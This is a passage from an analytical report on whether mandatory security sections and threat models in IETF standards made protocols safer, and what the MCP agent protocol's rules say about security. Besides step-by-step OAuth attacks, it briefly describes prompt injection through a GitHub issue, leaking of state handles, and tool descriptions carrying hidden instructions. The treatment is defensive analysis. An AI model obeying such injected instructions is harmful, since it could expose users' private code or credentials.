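There was no comparison group either. The internet changed greatly in the 1990s, and engineers everywhere had more reason to write about attacks. To separate the rule's effect from the effect of those changes, someone would need to measure specifications from a body with no such rule over the same years. Whitaker and colleagues offer only an anecdote on this point. Researchers who studied the login protocol for 5G mobile networks, whose specifications had no compulsory security section, read hundreds of pages of standards to work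 out what the protocol was supposed to protect. They presented a short statement of those goals as a substantial contribution of their paper.

Privacy offers a rough comparison within the IETF. RFC 6973 gives authors guidance on privacy, including a checklist, but doesn't require them to write a section on it. According to slides from an IETF session on human rights in protocol design, protocol designers had become more aware of privacy, and this showed in many of the documents that reached the steering group. But authors used the checklist only occasionally, the IETF could not sustain a privacy directorate, and the attention a document received depended heavily on who wrote and reviewed it. These are one presenter's impressions, without counts. They suggest that awareness can spread without a rule, and that a rule may mainly help by making the practice less dependent on individuals.

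### What counts as having a section

The 99% figure includes sections that contain no security analysis. In January 2025 the staff who prepare RFCs for publication noticed that a report on an Internet Architecture Board workshop had no security section. Mirja Kühlewind, one of the people responsible for the report, objected that security considerations weren't useful in workshop reports and that adding a sentence "just for the sake for process" was pointless. The staff agreed that the section wasn't necessary in this case, but they followed their process and added one sentence saying that the document was a workshop report and "does not impact the security of the Internet".

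Mahoney (2025), writing for the publication staff, then apologized for letting three earlier workshop reports through without the section at all. In one case, Mahoney had noted the omission on a checklist but forgotten to raise it with the authors. In the same message, Mahoney described the one-sentence denial as an established form, the "empty" section, which multiple RFCs have used.

People still put effort into following the rule, even for a document that everyone involved agreed didn't need it. If the steward of an agent convention checked only that a threat model was present, they would probably get one nearly every time, but some would be empty.

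### How far to trust the classifier

The classifier is weaker than its 82% accuracy suggests. In the hand-labelled test, 221 paragraphs were about security and 793 were not, so a program that always answered "not security" would have been right 78% of the time. Of the paragraphs that the classifier flagged as security text, 41% were not about security, and it missed 44% of the paragraphs that were.

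If the classifier made errors like these at the same rate in every period, it would get the amounts wrong but could still get the direction of the trend right. But the rate may have changed. To avoid labelling a huge training set by hand, Whitaker and colleagues labelled every paragraph inside a Security Considerations section as security text and every paragraph outside one as something else. They knew that these labels were often wrong and relied on the amount of data to compensate. But since no such section existed before 1990, the classifier learned what security text looks like almost entirely from later documents. It may well miss a warning written in the vocabulary of 1975, which would exaggerate the growth.

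The same shortcut inflates the estimate of how much of a security section is about security, because a program that has learned to recognize paragraphs from those sections will count most of their paragraphs as security text.

None of this affects the first three measures, which need no classifier. The larger worry for those is padding. The researchers acknowledge that authors may have repeated in the section what they had written elsewhere, or added irrelevant material to reach the length that reviewers expected, and that the study's methods can't detect either. Longer sections tended to have a smaller share of security text, with a moderate correlation of −0.52, which is a hint of padding.

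### When authors write it

A security section can improve a design only if authors write it while the design can still change. To see when authors write these sections, Whitaker and colleagues collected 125,946 versions of 33,706 drafts, 6,831 of which had become RFCs. They sorted the versions by how far along each draft was, so the first of two versions counts as half complete.

All six measures rose as drafts approached completion, but the increase was in the upper half of the distribution, and the middle barely changed. The researchers conclude that about half of drafts start with a small amount of security text and stay there, while the rest add theirs gradually, much of it in the later versions. They infer this from snapshots of the whole collection at each stage, so it doesn't establish what happened to any particular draft.

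The drafts also became more alike near the end, as sections with an unusually low or high share of security text moved toward the norm. The researchers suspect that some authors were adjusting to the IETF's expectations at the last minute, which could mean adding real analysis to a thin section or filler to a concise one.

Late additions also have an innocent explanation. Authors can't discuss the security of a feature they haven't designed yet, so Whitaker and colleagues don't accuse anyone of neglect. A reviewer's late question may also expose a real fault in time to fix it. Even so, the pattern counts against the argument that a compulsory section makes designers think about attacks early, because in many drafts most of the written security discussion was added after the main decisions. A steward that asked for a threat model only when a proposal came up for its final vote could expect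 the same result.

Drafts that became RFCs had more security text at every stage than drafts that didn't. The researchers think this is more likely because successful drafts were better developed in general than because the IETF rejected work with poor security sections.

### More words, but much the same ones

If the section made authors keep up with new threats, its language should have changed over the years. *Textual Analysis Methodology for Security Considerations Sections* (McFadden and Mills, 2020) describes an experiment that used scripts to extract the security sections from each year's RFCs from 2003 to 2019 and count the words. McFadden and Mills wanted to see whether major internet security incidents had affected the wording, and found that "no significant re-wording took place".

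The ten most common words in 2004 included "security", "key", "authentication", "message" and "attack". In 2019 they included "security", "server", "data", "message" and "attack". Mills and McFadden (2020) presented these results in *Analyzing Security Considerations* and asked whether the overlap was counter-intuitive, given how much the threats had changed.

Lists of the most common words might not show whether what specifications say has changed, because a section on a new attack will still consist mostly of words like "message" and "server". The name of a new attack could appear in fifty RFCs without getting near the top ten. It is also unclear what would have counted as a significant change, since only five of the ten words from 2004 were still on the list in 2019. One of the new words was "xmpp-grid", the name of a single technology, which shows that a few documents can easily affect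 a year's list.

The work was also preliminary. The scripts were meant to ignore the word "used", yet it appears in the top ten for three of the four sample years. After the presentation, several people asked why privacy and surveillance were missing from the results. McFadden and Mills reported that neither word turned up in a quick check of the sections of later RFCs, although "privacy" is among the 75 most common words in their own appendix. They had proposed a fuller study in which people would read the sections and sort them by type, but had not carried it out by August 2020.

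The scripts also counted which RFCs the sections cited. RFC 4301, which describes a general security architecture for internet traffic, was cited most in 2009. McFadden and Mills suspect that many sections consisted of little more than a line pointing to it, and that some of these were "lip service". A reference can be appropriate when a new protocol inherits its security from an old one, but someone would have to read the sections to find out how often that was the case.

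These results are compatible with the growth that Whitaker and colleagues measured. Authors after 2003 wrote more than their predecessors, but they may have written mostly about the same concerns. They were following unchanged guidelines, which do not cover several problems that became important later, such as attacks that hijack the system for looking up internet addresses, or attacks like Spectre, which extract secrets by exploiting how a processor works. Whitaker and colleagues therefore recommend updating the guidelines regularly.

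### The rest of the specification

A security section is a small part of most RFCs, and programmers build products mainly from the other parts. *Investigating Potential Security Vulnerability Manifestation through Various Analyses & Inferences* (Lewis, 2021), a study for the security company NCC Group, explored how the whole RFC series prescribes security, using a graph database of the properties of almost 8,900 RFCs. Lewis judged the security requirements to be inconsistent and suggested that this may help explain how flaws arise in protocols and in the products that implement them.

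CircleID's *The Insecurity of Ambiguous Standards* (2021), a commentary by the network architect Russ White, reports more specific findings, apparently from the same research. About 40% of RFCs contained no capitalized keywords such as MUST and SHOULD. The RFCs on the Session Initiation Protocol, which sets up internet phone calls, used the ambiguous keywords SHOULD and MAY most often, and products based on them had the most recorded flaws. The researchers call this suggestive but "not conclusive".

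Both findings are somewhat weaker than they appear. RFC 2119 defined the keywords only in 1997, after nearly a quarter of the RFCs in the collection had been published. Many of the others report or advise and have no rules to state. Internet telephony has a large and widely used family of specifications, which will tend to have more optional rules and more reported flaws because of its size and use.

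According to White, the ambiguity usually has a purpose. Somebody thinks of a case in which a strict rule would get in the way, or two companies have customers who want different things, and the working group settles on a MAY or a SHOULD that suits everyone. Each exception looks harmless when the group agrees to it. The danger comes from combinations of exceptions that nobody examined, and an author who doesn't notice a combination won't describe it in the security section.

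More recent work finds the same kind of problem in specifications whose purpose is security. RPKI is a system that lets network operators verify who is entitled to announce a block of internet addresses. *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026) traces many of RPKI's security and stability problems to its RFCs, where the text is vague, contradicts itself or leaves behaviour undefined. The study did not assess the security sections, so it can't show whether better ones would have helped. But although these RFCs dealt with attacks from the start and were required to discuss security, their ordinary instructions still left gaps that programmers had to fill by guesswork.

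## Did it make protocols safer?

Nobody has measured whether mandatory security sections made internet protocols safer. Whitaker and colleagues, who measured the growth in security text, thought a satisfactory study of this question would be very difficult and perhaps impossible.

As with the growth in text, there is no comparison group, and protocols from other standards bodies differ in many other ways. Counting reported flaws doesn't solve the problem, because a flaw can come from the protocol's design, a programmer's mistake or a badly configured server, and separate figures for each specification are hard to get. Widely used protocols also attract more researchers, who find more flaws in them. And if an author notices an attack while writing the security section and changes the design, the prevented flaw never appears in the count.

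The steps between a security analysis and a safer user are easier to examine. Someone has to find the threat, designers have to change the protocol, programmers have to implement the change in their products, and operators have to switch it on. There is evidence about each step, but most of it covers one protocol at a time, and protocols are probably studied more after something has gone wrong.

### OAuth, from 2013 to 2026

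OAuth 2.0 is the protocol behind many "Log in with" buttons. It lets a person give an app access to an account at another company without revealing the password to the app, and MCP uses it to control access to servers. A typical login goes like this:

1. The person clicks the button. The app redirects the browser to the other company's authorization server, along with a random value called the state, which later helps the app check that the reply belongs to the same session.
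2. The person logs in at that server and agrees to share the data.
3. The server redirects the browser back to the app with the state and a short-lived code.
4. The app sends the code to the authorization server and receives an access token in exchange.
5. The app uses the token to fetch the data, or to find out who the person is.

The IETF published a separate threat model for OAuth in January 2013, shortly after the protocol itself. RFC 6819, *OAuth 2.0 Threat Model and Security Considerations* (Lodderstedt, McGloin and Hunt, 2013), covers assumptions, threats and countermeasures in about 70 pages. It assumes an attacker with unlimited resources who can read all traffic between the app and the servers, and it allows for any two of the three parties to an exchange conspiring against the third. It doesn't estimate how likely each threat is, because that depends on where a company uses OAuth.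 It also excludes apps that aren't tied to one deployment and have to discover their servers as they run, such as a general mail program.

Fett, Küsters and Schmitz (2016), in *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*, checked mathematically whether advice of this kind was enough. They modeled browsers, web servers, attackers, and OAuth with the 2013 recommendations in place. They found four attacks while trying to prove that no attacker could reach a person's data, log in as that person, or switch the person's session to the attacker's account.

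The most serious was the mix-up attack, which affects apps that accept logins through several companies. Suppose one of those companies is honest and the attacker runs another:

1. A person chooses to log in through the honest company. The attacker, who is on the same Wi-Fi network, intercepts this first request and changes the choice to the attacker's company. The request contains no password, so the app's developers may not have seen a need to encrypt it.
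2. The app replies with a redirect to the attacker's server. The attacker changes it to point to the honest server.
3. The person logs in at the honest server, as intended, and that server sends a code back to the app.
4. The app has the attacker's company on record as the person's choice, so it sends the code to the attacker's server.
5. The attacker uses the code to log in to the app as that person.

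The app couldn't detect the switch because the reply in step 3 contained no reliable information about which server had sent it. Fett and colleagues proposed adding the server's identity to the reply so that the app could compare it with the recorded choice. They also described a version of the attack that requires no control over the network. In that version, the person picks the attacker's company, and its server redirects the browser to the honest company's server.

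Another attack worked if an authorization server redirected the browser with the status code 307 straight after the login, because the browser would then send the login form on to the app, password included. The OAuth standard had left the choice of redirect open as an "implementation detail". In a third attack, a browser leaked the state to an outside website through the Referer header, which carries the address of the page the visitor came from. In the fourth, an attacker could log a person in to the attacker's own account at apps that relied on the return address alone to identify which company had replied.

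The 2013 threat model may have missed these attacks partly because of how it described the system. It allowed for conspiracies among three parties, but the mix-up attack involves a second authorization server, and an app that works with many servers was close to what the document had put out of scope. The threat model came closer to covering the state leak. It lists access tokens leaking through the same header, but the IETF's OAuth working group confirmed that nobody had reported that an attacker could exploit the state in this way. Other researchers had already found an attack related to the mix-up attack in the login systems of particular social networks, and Fett and colleagues showed that the underlying problem was in the standard.

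The researchers reproduced all four attacks on real software, including Facebook's software development kit and the website of the New York Times. The working groups for OAuth and for OpenID Connect, a login standard built on it, confirmed the attacks. The researchers then added the fixes to their model and completed their proof.

*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (RFC 9700; Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, January 2025) turned the findings into rules. Fett is one of its four authors, and its description of the mix-up attack follows the 2016 paper. An app that uses more than one authorization server must now defend against mix-up attacks. A server MUST NOT accidentally forward a person's credentials in a redirect, and an app SHOULD discard the state after using it once. The RFC also replaced the 2013 document's implied attacker with five explicit types, including one who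 runs authorization servers alongside the honest ones.

The documents show very clearly how analysis led to changed rules, but the process was slow. The general guidance came nine years after the discovery, when OAuth was already in use across the web. According to the guidance, following it may stop some existing systems from working together.

It is less clear how much credit the written threat model deserves. It let Fett and colleagues assume that implementers had dealt with the known attacks and concentrate on what was left. But although specialists had written it carefully, they missed an attack that let strangers log in as other people, and it took a formal proof to find it.

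A proof also holds only within its model. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026), a working-group draft from July, describes attacks that researchers have discovered since RFC 9700. One of them generalizes the mix-up attack to services that connect to many tools on a person's behalf, such as an agentic AI service. Members of the public can contribute some of these tools. A person who connects a malicious one is sent to an honest tool's login server, which may not ask for consent if the person has approved the service before. The service then sends the resulting authorization code to the attacker. This version can exploit confusion between two tools or two customers of the same service, as well as between two authorization servers as in the original attack.

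In the chat log of a September 2025 meeting (IETF, 2025), Pieter Kasselman predicted that the group would keep discovering new issues forever and suggested a mechanism for updating the guidance. Other participants pointed out that the IETF can add more RFCs to the same numbered set of best practices, so citing the set covers all of them.

### Analysis before publication

OAuth's designers got this analysis more than three years after they had published the protocol, but the designers of TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, got theirs while they could still change the drafts. In 2016, for example, Cas Cremers and colleagues used an automated prover to examine the tenth draft together with a planned feature for authenticating users late in a connection. They found that the two together would let an attacker impersonate a user. The working group confirmed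 the problem more than two years before it published the final version in August 2018.

A fault in a draft is much easier to fix, because nobody has to replace working software. TLS 1.3 is therefore good evidence that analysis can improve a design if it comes early enough, but weaker evidence for compulsory documentation. Researchers wanted to study TLS because so much depends on it, and the working group welcomed them. Requiring a security section in every RFC would not have brought the same experts to a less famous protocol.

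Whitaker and colleagues argue for compulsory sections by citing the 5G login protocol, whose goals outside analysts had to reconstruct. David Basin and colleagues did so in 2018 and found that the protocol met some critical goals only under assumptions missing from the standard.

A list of goals and assumptions would at least have saved the analysts that work. It might also have helped the designers, who could have noticed an unstated assumption while writing the list. But the 5G case can't confirm this, because nobody knows what the designers would have written.

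### A security section that was wrong

RFC 8342, published in 2018, describes how network equipment should organise its stored configuration. Its 115-word security section stated that the architecture had no security impact. Whitaker and colleagues recount how researchers showed within the year that it did.

Their attack concerned networks in which a central controller stores rules for handling each flow of traffic. Rules can expire or fall out of use, and the RFC didn't specify who should clear them from the controller's configuration store. An attacker could use this omission to cause a denial of service, presumably by making rules accumulate faster than anything removed them.

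Since 2003, RFC 3552 has required authors to discuss seven attacks, including denial of service. The section didn't mention denial of service, so the authors had broken an existing rule and nobody had stopped them. If they had asked how somebody might overload a controller, they might well have noticed that its store could fill up. But they could easily have written about denial of service in general terms without thinking of the expired rules.

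A word count would not have shown that this section was bad. Its length was typical, and the whole RFC had more security text than 61% of RFCs. The section covered none of the ten topics that Whitaker and colleagues looked for, but many harmless sections don't cover any either. They conclude that a program would need more context to recognize a document that should have discussed security and didn't.

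A false denial of security problems may be worse than a blank section, because an implementer who trusts it has less reason to look for problems. But it also gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge.

### Thirteen versions of QUIC

After designers document an attack and a defence, programmers still have to implement the defence. QUIC is the protocol that carries HTTP/3, the newest version of HTTP. Its 2021 specification, RFC 9000, has a long security section that explains attacks and recommends defences. Tatschner, Peters and colleagues checked 13 open-source implementations, including ones from Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare and Facebook, against ten of the RFC's recommendations in *A Quic(k) Security Overview* (2023).

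| What the attacker does | Keyword for the defence | Implementations that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Tricks a server into sending traffic to a victim | SHOULD | 13 |
| Opens a large number of data streams | MUST | 13 |
| Forces a connection down to an older version | MUST | 6 |
| Alters the markings that signal congestion | none | 4 |
| Confirms packets that never arrived, to speed up the sender | MAY | 3 |
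| Holds many connections open for as long as possible | SHOULD | 3 |
| Sends fragmented data to use up memory | SHOULD | 1 |
| Cuts connections by abusing reset messages | MUST | 1 at most |
| Wastes processing time with legitimate messages | SHOULD and MAY | 0, and 1 in part |
| Infers the contents of packets from their length | none | 0 |

Only four projects supported the optional feature that the congestion-marking attack exploits, and all four had the defence, so the figure for that attack is better than it looks. For most of the other attacks, more than half the projects showed no sign of the recommended response.

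Tatschner and colleagues blame the standard's complexity and its many optional items. The results only partly fit that explanation, because every project addressed one defence marked SHOULD and almost none addressed another marked MUST. Programmers may have found some defences easier to build, or recognized certain attacks from earlier protocols. Limits on the number of streams, for example, are a normal part of how QUIC works, and the specification explains in detail how to set them. Its advice on fragmented data is vaguer, with suggestions such as not committing too much memory.

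The survey could also make the implementations look worse than they are, because it relied on keyword searches of source code, issue trackers and proposed changes. Such searches miss defences that nobody labelled. They can show that developers were aware of a problem, but not that their defence works. Three of the projects were developed largely in private, so there was little discussion to search. Nobody tested whether the missing defences left any of the 13 open to a real attack, which the researchers call an open question.

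Some omissions are deliberate. Researchers described the false-confirmation attack on TCP, an older protocol, in 2005, and the countermeasures are well known. TCP's developers decided against them because they would have reduced performance. A threat model can make such a decision visible, but the defence would still reduce performance.

Developers may not implement a defence even when a standard requires it. RFC 9000 mentions padding, which hides the true length of a packet, but doesn't require it. A later standard from another group, for sending internet address lookups over QUIC, states that implementations MUST add padding to protect against analysis of packet lengths. By 2023, developers had requested the necessary function in at least two QUIC projects, in one case citing the new standard, but nobody had written it.

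### What OAuth providers left out

The evidence on implementation is better for OAuth, because researchers tested running services rather than inferring their behaviour from source code. Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen (2022) built OAuch, a tool with 113 tests of the security rules and recommendations in the OAuth standards, and used it on 100 public authorization servers.

The average server didn't implement 34% of the security measures, including 20% of those the standards require. These gaps left 97 of the 100 servers with no defence at all against at least one documented threat, with an average of four such threats per server. No server fully defended against every threat. The researchers checked the tool's predictions by carrying out four kinds of attack themselves, and found that false positives and false negatives were both at about 1.5%.

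These results are more favourable to normative requirements than the QUIC survey was. If servers had 80% of the required measures but only 66% of all measures, they must have had less than 66% of the optional ones. The wording may have caused the difference, but standards writers may also reserve MUST for measures that are easy to implement or essential to the protocol.

The written threat model was useful because it was much easier to convert into tests than a security section of general warnings would have been. The 2013 document lists 49 threats and matches each with countermeasures, and a draft of the later guidance added six more. Philippaerts and colleagues turned 36 of these 55 threats into automatic checks. Most of the others concerned the app or the user, or had nothing to do with the protocol. An operator who runs these checks gets a list of missing defences and the threats each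 would stop.

Even so, nine years after the threat model was published, nearly every provider had ignored some of it. In RFC 9700, Lodderstedt and colleagues similarly concluded that attackers were still exploiting weaknesses the 2013 document had mostly covered, so its successor needed more specific recommendations and defences that were easier to build.

### Protections left switched off

A protection can exist in a standard and in software and still do nothing because operators don't use it. DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the system that looks up internet addresses, so that attackers can't forge the answers. Similar extensions exist for BGP, the protocol networks use to tell one another where to send traffic. In 2019, Whitaker and colleagues described both as many years old and rarely used. This is partly because a network that signs its data gains little until other networks check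 the signatures.

In *SoK*, a survey of how protocol design leads to misconfiguration, Fiebig, Lichtblau and colleagues (2016) observe that protocols built to withstand every conceivable attack are often complex and hard to deploy. If the documentation is also poor, operators leave the security features off. A threat model that led designers to add a defence for every threat it listed could therefore make a protocol less safe in use, even if the design looked safer on paper.

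Good documentation isn't always enough either. TFTP, a very simple file transfer protocol, can't check who is requesting a file, so operators have to keep its servers off the public internet. According to Fiebig and colleagues, the manuals for the common TFTP servers are short, discuss the security issues sensibly and suggest appropriate settings. Yet in 2014, other researchers found more than 600,000 TFTP servers that anyone on the internet could reach.

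Safe defaults require less of the operator. The survey gives the example of vsFTPd, a server for the older file transfer protocol FTP. Its developers ship it locked down, and an operator has to make a considerable effort to allow anonymous visitors or let them change files. Choosing such defaults requires knowing which settings are dangerous. A threat model can help with that, and the defaults then protect operators whether or not they have read it.

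### Threat modelling in New York

The best-known field test of threat modelling took place at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems, rather than at a standards body. In a study reported in 2018, Rock Stevens and colleagues taught 25 of its staff a method adapted from military planning, in which people identify what an organisation most depends on, how an adversary could attack it, and what would prevent that.

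Thirty days after the training, 20 of the 25 participants were regularly using the method at work without reminders. The organisation put some of the defences they proposed into use. Within 120 days, these had blocked 541 intrusion attempts and prevented attackers from taking over five privileged accounts, and staff had fixed three vulnerabilities in public servers.

The study reported actual security results, which is rare in this field, but it had no control group. Professional defenders might have come up with some of the same measures if they had spent the time on another structured review, or without any review. Another defence might also have stopped the blocked intrusion attempts later, so a blocked attempt is not necessarily a prevented break-in. A controlled trial would have given similar staff a different kind of training and compared what each group found and fixed.

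The setting also matters, because Cyber Command's staff could analyse a threat, choose a defence and have it running within weeks, all in one organisation that would itself be harmed by an attack. A protocol's designers have to persuade outside developers to implement a defence and other people to turn it on. The New York results give reason to expect that threat modelling helps people find useful defences, but not that publishing a threat model will lead other companies to adopt them.

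### Where the evidence runs out

The evidence is strongest that analysis changed protocol design. In both OAuth and TLS 1.3, named researchers found specific attacks, and the working groups acknowledged them. OAuth's later guidance includes rules to address those attacks. There is also good evidence that documented defences often go unused in implementation and deployment, but very little on whether they would have been used even less if no one had documented them. No one has compared OAuth providers with providers of a similar protocol that lacked a threat model.

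The idea that requiring threat models produces useful analysis is mostly conjecture. The IETF's rule required OAuth's designers to write a security section, but it didn't require the separate 70-page threat model or the proof that academics spent years on. RFC 8342 shows how little an author could write and still get published. A rule might still help by giving analysts stated goals to test, as the 5G case suggests, or by prompting a few authors to notice faults that never become public.

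A steward that handles many similar proposals could learn more by asking for a written threat model with a random half of them, then having reviewers look for faults in all the designs without knowing which proposals were in that half.

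## What do agent conventions say about security today?

MCP's maintainers already require a security section in every formal proposal to change the protocol, but under their guidelines an author who finds no security implications doesn't have to give reasons. None of MCP's main security pages is a threat model of the whole protocol. The pages are detailed and often strict about logins and access tokens, but they have much less on hostile text that an agent might take as an instruction.

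### A section in every proposal

The rule took its present form in November 2025, when *PR-Based SEP Workflow* (Cooper and Soria Parra, 2025) moved proposals from GitHub discussion threads into files stored alongside the specification and set the headings every file must have. "Security Implications" is second to last, before the reference implementation. The core maintainers accepted the change within eight days, by eight votes to none.

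Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* currently require that "Security Implications are stated explicitly, including when there are none." An author can't omit the section but can write only "none" in it. This is close to Postel's 1993 rule. The guidelines have no equivalent of the requirement Rescorla and Korver added ten years later, to name the attacks that are out of scope and explain why.

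A drafting guide in MCP's own repository is stricter than the guidelines. The guide, which Open Skill Index's *Modelcontextprotocol draft-sep* reproduces, is a skill for AI agents that help people write proposals. Before drafting, the agent must ask the author six questions. The last is whether the proposal affects what attackers can reach, for example through a new login process or a changed trust boundary. Even "none identified" needs reasoning. This rule is better because a reviewer can check the reasoning. But it only affects authors who use the skill, and an agent can produce plausible reasoning for an author who hasn't thought about attacks. The reproduced copy also still describes sponsorship rules that the maintainers have since replaced.

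MCP authors have to write the section earlier than many RFC authors seem to. They fill in the template before the core maintainers vote and add the specification's final wording afterwards. But the maintainers can't accept a proposal without a working prototype, so somebody has usually built the design by then.

The guidelines are less clear about what happens when a proposal's security section is poor. The criteria for acceptance are a working prototype, clear benefit, community support, and fit with the roadmap and design principles, and they don't include security. Insufficient motivation alone can get a proposal rejected, but the guidelines set no such penalty for an insufficient security section. The maintainers can still turn down a proposal they consider dangerous, but an author with an extra day would probably spend it on the prototype rather than the security section.

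### From one sentence to a short threat model

The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) list contains 46 proposals, all but one of them final. Ten concern MCP's own processes, five add optional extensions, and the other 31 are on the Standards Track, which is mainly for changes to the protocol. Judging by their titles, at least eight are about security, mostly logins.

One of the eight is SEP-1024, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025). Some applications let people install an MCP server on their own computer with one click, and the click can run a command the user never sees. An attacker could put a harmful command in an install link and post it on social media. Under SEP-1024, the application MUST show the whole command, warn that it may be dangerous, and wait for the user to approve or cancel.

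Delimarsky's security section lists four benefits of this dialog and three residual risks. Users may approve a malicious command despite the warning, attackers may disguise a command as legitimate, and developers may build the dialog incorrectly. Together with the proposal's earlier description of the attack, the section covers all five parts of a threat model in about a page.

SEP-1024 is weakest on handling the remaining risk. Its first response to users who ignore warnings is clear warning language. Sandboxing, which restricts what a program can reach on the computer, would limit the damage even after a bad decision, but the proposal only recommends it. The main defence, a consent dialog, didn't come from the proposal's analysis, since the code editors Visual Studio Code and Cursor already had one. The proposal's contribution was to require other applications to add one.

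At the other extreme, Cooper and Soria Parra's entire security section reads: "No new security considerations beyond the standard code review process for pull requests." That is mostly fair, because their proposal changed paperwork, not the protocol. But under the current version of their process, an author adds the specification's wording after the vote, so a dishonest author could try to slip in a rule that nobody approved. A sponsor checks the text before it becomes final, and one more sentence in the security section could have described both the threat and this check.

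A proposal's security section can also understate how much thought went into security. For example, *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions* (Barbettini and Dawson, 2025) proposes that a server needing a password or a payment send the user to a trusted web page, so that the secret never passes through the MCP client. The whole proposal responds to a threat, and its abstract already describes the trust boundary. A reader who checked only the security section would miss this. Similarly, Whitaker and colleagues found that two thirds of the security text in RFCs is outside the security sections.

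### Changes and the whole protocol

The rule for changes doesn't apply to MCP's original design, which Anthropic released in November 2024. All the proposals on the list date from 2025 or later. The basic arrangement, in which a model reads tool descriptions and results written by other people, therefore never needed a Security Implications section.

Large changes can also be spread over several proposals. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, the July 2026 revision made MCP stateless, so a server no longer has to remember a client between requests. One proposal removed the handshake that opened a connection. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) removed sessions, and a third proposal changed how servers request further information from clients. The handshake proposal explicitly leaves session management to the other two. The template includes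 a security section for each proposal, but it has no step for examining the three together.

The removal of sessions shows why someone should document threat models. A server that needs to keep track of something, such as a shopping cart, now issues a handle, an identifier that the client sends back with later requests. In Alexander's design, the model itself carries the handle from one call to the next. This makes the handle part of the conversation, so a prompt injection might get the model to reveal it.

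Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* covers stolen handles. Servers MUST NOT treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, and SHOULD tie each handle to the user who received it. A server that does both will refuse a handle from anyone else. But the page states only that an attacker "obtains or guesses" a handle, so developers won't learn from it that the model could leak one.

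The Security Interest Group for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is responsible for describing security across the whole protocol, and its charter includes developing "a shared, layered view of MCP attack surfaces". The layers run from how a client establishes a server's identity, through the server's behaviour, to the records left afterwards. This view would give people writing proposals a common starting point, like the one W3C's threat model offers for the web.

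The Security Interest Group has limited influence over proposals. Under the Model Context Protocol's rules, interest groups discuss a subject, while working groups produce proposals and code. Only a working group or the core maintainers can sponsor a proposal, and the guidelines don't require the Security Interest Group to see it at any step. An older version of the group's charter, Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter*, had the group review security-relevant proposals. In the current version, the group "vets" them and passes validated work to whoever owns the subject. The group holds monthly calls, but the core maintainers decide on proposals every two weeks, so a proposal could be accepted before the group discusses it unless somebody raises it in the group's chat channel.

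Other groups are responsible for login mechanisms, network encryption and the server registry. This puts specialists in charge of each subject, but it makes a shared threat model more important, because attacks often combine weaknesses in several areas.

Outsiders have written part of a threat model for MCP. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), a group hosted by the standards body OASIS, published a list of almost forty threats to MCP in twelve categories, with defences for each. The list separates old threats that AI makes worse from new ones. The Security Interest Group's charter includes working with the coalition on such material. A2A has had similar help from Lotfi and colleagues, who wrote the attacker description discussed earlier. Outsiders may well find more attacks than a protocol's designers do, but they can't decide which attacks the protocol is supposed to withstand. Developers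 need to know that to work out which attacks they must defend against themselves.

### Strict about tokens, relaxed about consent

The overview of the Model Context Protocol specification states, "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool." In the GitHub example, a host that followed this rule would give the programmer a chance to stop the agent from posting private code. But the "must" is in lower case, and the same page states that such words are binding only in capitals, so a host that never asks for consent still conforms to the specification.

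The overview then concedes that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". It says implementers SHOULD build consent into their applications, control access and document the security implications. The limitation is real, since no message between two programs can prove that a person read and understood a dialog. But that doesn't explain the lower case. The protocol can't verify the dialog for installing local servers either, yet Delimarsky's proposal makes it a MUST. The maintainers could have done the same for dangerous tool calls. They may have had good reasons not to, because an agent that stops for approval at every step is tiresome and people learn to click through. A threat model would be the natural place to explain that choice.

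The overview does warn about hostile text, saying that descriptions of how a tool behaves should count as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This wouldn't help much in the GitHub example, where the attack is in an issue rather than a tool description and arrives through a server the programmer has good reason to trust.

The text on logins is much firmer. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) resembles the security section of a good RFC. It covers nine topics, and most of them consist of an attack in a sentence or two followed by rules against it. For example, an attacker who captures the short-lived code from an OAuth login could try to exchange it for an access token. The client prevents this with a method called PKCE:

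1. The client invents a secret and sends the authorization server a scrambled version of it at the start of the login.
2. The server returns the code through the browser, where an attacker might capture it.
3. The client sends the code back together with the original secret.
4. The server scrambles the secret and checks that it matches the earlier version. An attacker who has only the code fails this test.

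The client MUST check that the server supports PKCE and MUST refuse to continue if it doesn't. An outsider can test this by connecting a client to a server without PKCE and seeing whether the client refuses.

Some of the duties on that page fall on authorization servers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification doesn't cover how those servers are implemented, presumably because many companies already have such servers. So some of the protection depends on software whose developers may never have read MCP's rules.

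The best-practices page is longer and covers about ten subjects. Its first is the confused deputy, a program with legitimate access that an attacker tricks into using it on the attacker's behalf. The deputy here is an MCP server that gives many clients access to another company's service but appears to that company as a single client:

1. A user logs in through the MCP server. The other company stores a cookie in the browser recording that the user has approved this server.
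2. An attacker registers a new client with the MCP server, giving the attacker's own web address as the place to send replies. The attacker then sends the user a link that starts a login for that client.
3. The user clicks. The other company finds the cookie and skips its consent screen.
4. The MCP server sends the login code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and acts as the user.

To prevent this, the server MUST keep a record of which clients each user has approved, and ask the user for consent itself before forwarding a new client. The page specifies what the consent screen must show, including the address that will receive the reply. The page thus links the threat to exact rules, as W3C's guide recommends.

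The page also states the residual risk in one important case. An MCP client deals with many authorization servers, so the mix-up attack on OAuth applies to it. In the defence, which Fett and colleagues proposed in 2016, the server identifies itself in its reply and the client checks that this is the server it meant to use. PKCE doesn't help, because the client sends its secret to the attacker along with the code. According to the page, the defence "provides no protection" if the honest server omits its identity, but the requirement for servers to include it is only a SHOULD. The current Model Context Protocol draft says that a later revision will probably make this a MUST.

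The page has no section on prompt injection or on tool descriptions with hidden instructions, although the NSA lists both among the problems that researchers have demonstrated with MCP. It is meant mainly for people who build login flows, run servers or evaluate systems for security, which may explain the omissions. A developer can therefore follow every rule on the page and still build an agent that follows instructions in the stranger's GitHub issue.

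### What the NSA criticised

The NSA published its assessment in May 2026, when the November 2025 revision was current. It found that MCP's security depended on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". The revision that followed in July dealt with some of its specific complaints:

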